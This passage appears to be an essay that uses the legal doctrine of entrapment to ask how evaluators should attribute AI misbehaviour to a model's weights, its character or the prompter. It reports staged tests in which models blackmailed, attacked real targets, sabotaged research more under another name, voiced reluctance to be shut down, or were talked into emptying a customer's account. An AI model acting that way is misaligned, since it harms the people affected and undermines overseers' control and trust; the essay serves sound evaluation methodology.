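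Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that courts should assess predisposition from the moment the government first suggests the crime, and that the earlier letters did not suggest one. Applied to the transcript, her test could mean starting from the last question, when the rate was already 400 in 1,000, so the model would count as predisposed. She and the majority disagreed about when to start assessing predisposition, and the same choice makes a model's prior hard to define. O'Connor also warned that every defendant would now blame something an agent had said earlier. Someone who took a bribe could say that the description of the money was so enticing that it created his willingness to take it.

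The majority gave little weight to the magazines Jacobson had bought legally, because an inclination toward a broad range of acts, some of them lawful, is poor evidence of readiness to commit a particular crime. Testers should be equally careful about inferring specific behavior from a model's general tendencies. For example, a model that often talks about its feelings won't necessarily object to being shut down.

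The test works better for models than for people in two respects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *647. Entrapment*, prosecutors may use other crimes to show predisposition, but *Jacobson* casts doubt on using crimes committed after the government's first contact. The contact might have caused those crimes too. A new chat with the same weights ordinarily carries nothing over from an old one, so later evidence about a model is as good as earlier evidence. Testers can also repeat the whole conversation hundreds of times, which a court cannot do with a defendant.

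The translation fails in other respects. The majority thought Jacobson would probably have obeyed the law if "left to his own devices", but a model has no equivalent condition, so someone has to choose a context to stand in for it. A person can also decline a plain offer of drugs without disobeying anyone, but developers train assistants to do what users ask, so a model that accepts a plain offer may only be following an instruction. An opportunity that nobody mentions, like the ones in Google DeepMind's coding tasks, is a closer equivalent to the offer made to a person.

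The entrapment defense also has a different purpose, which is to restrain governments, so a person whose friend talks him into a crime can't use it. If a user persuades a company's AI agent to empty a customer's account, the model won't be prosecuted, but someone still has to bear the loss. Evidence that the user created the tendency is a good reason to blame the user, but it doesn't clear the developer, who might have been able to make the model harder to persuade, or the company that gave the model access to the accounts.

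### The ordinary model

Some American states instead use an objective test of entrapment, which is whether the government's inducement would have led an ordinary law-abiding person to commit the crime, regardless of the defendant's character. The nearest equivalent for a model is to give the same prompt to other models. If most of them misbehave, the prompt is mainly responsible, and if only one does, that model is probably unusual.

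AISI's exercise was roughly a comparison of this kind. Mythos 5 went after real targets in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other six models did so in 1 of their 79, which suggests that the exercise alone did not cause the behavior. But Mythos 5 may have received the faulty prompts more often. The comparison also mixes propensity with capability, because a less capable model might never get as far as inventing false identities, however willing it was.

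By the same test, the blackmail scenario is mainly to blame for the blackmail, since the same prompts led models from several companies to blackmail. thezvi draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the behavior is unlikely to be a weird edge case. The law can excuse people for doing what an ordinary person would have done, on the assumption that ordinary people mostly behave acceptably. Nobody has shown that ordinary models do, and they may share faults because they learned from much of the same text. A better standard might be what a decent employee would do after reading the same emails.

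The result also depends on which models the tester includes. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the same cue affected some models much more than others, so a prompt that seems impossible to resist in one group of models could seem to have little effect in another.

### What a prompter may claim

A user who says "I revealed that it fears shutdown" leaves out what "it" refers to, in which contexts the supposed fear appears, and what the user did to bring it out. A better claim would state all three. The numbers in the claims below are invented.

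For the neutral transcript, the user could say:

> In new chats that open with a plain question about the model, these weights produce "I do not want to be shut down" in 12 percent of replies. I used 20 wordings of the question, none of which mentioned shutdown, and I counted every reply.

This comes closest to the original claim, because the tendency is in the weights, appears across a stated range of contexts and depends little on the user. If the sentence had appeared in only one of 1,000 replies and the user had published that one, an accurate report would state that the user asked 1,000 times and selected that reply.

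Even the 12 percent figure measures only how often the model writes a sentence, and fear would involve more than that. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that models' stated refusals to take shortcuts did not predict whether they took them. To claim that a model is averse to shutdown, a user would also need to show that it acts to avoid shutdown when it has the chance, and that it doesn't act the same way in an equally awkward conflict about desserts. None of these rates can show whether such an aversion would feel like anything.

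For the frightened-robot transcript:

When a user tells these weights to play a robot and specifies that the robot is terrified of being switched off, the weights produce a plea in 90 percent of replies.

The user may claim that the model can play the part and usually will when asked. A company that makes talking toys might want to know this, but a company that gives its agents access to email should also find out whether the model's actions fit the part as well as its words.

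The forty-turn transcript needs one claim about the conversation and another about the weights:

> At the start of this conversation, a plain question produced the sentence in 1 of every 1,000 copies. After my forty turns, it did so in 400 of every 1,000. I regenerated six of the model's replies and kept the ones that interested me most.

When 100 other people conversed with the model as something with preferences, the same weights produced the sentence in 35 percent of final replies.

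A user who has evidence only for the first claim has shown that this conversation acquired a disposition and that the user helped create it. The second claim is about a general tendency, and the user could fairly say that the transcript helped reveal it.

The user may contribute more to a model's answer than it seems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that a model asked the same question twice treats the repetition as a request for a different answer, and suggests that this may partly explain the results of several recent studies that use long conversations. If a user keeps asking whether a model really has no preferences, the model may eventually answer that it has some for this reason. To check, the user could repeat a neutral question just as often and see whether that answer changes too.

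A claim about the character needs a separate test. Kutasov and colleagues found that in one of Anthropic's staged tests, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. A user could likewise change the assistant's name throughout the forty turns and rerun the last question. If the model then produced the sentence much more often, the sentence would reflect how the model writes AI characters in general more than it reflects the assistant, and "Claude fears shutdown" would attribute the fear to the wrong character.
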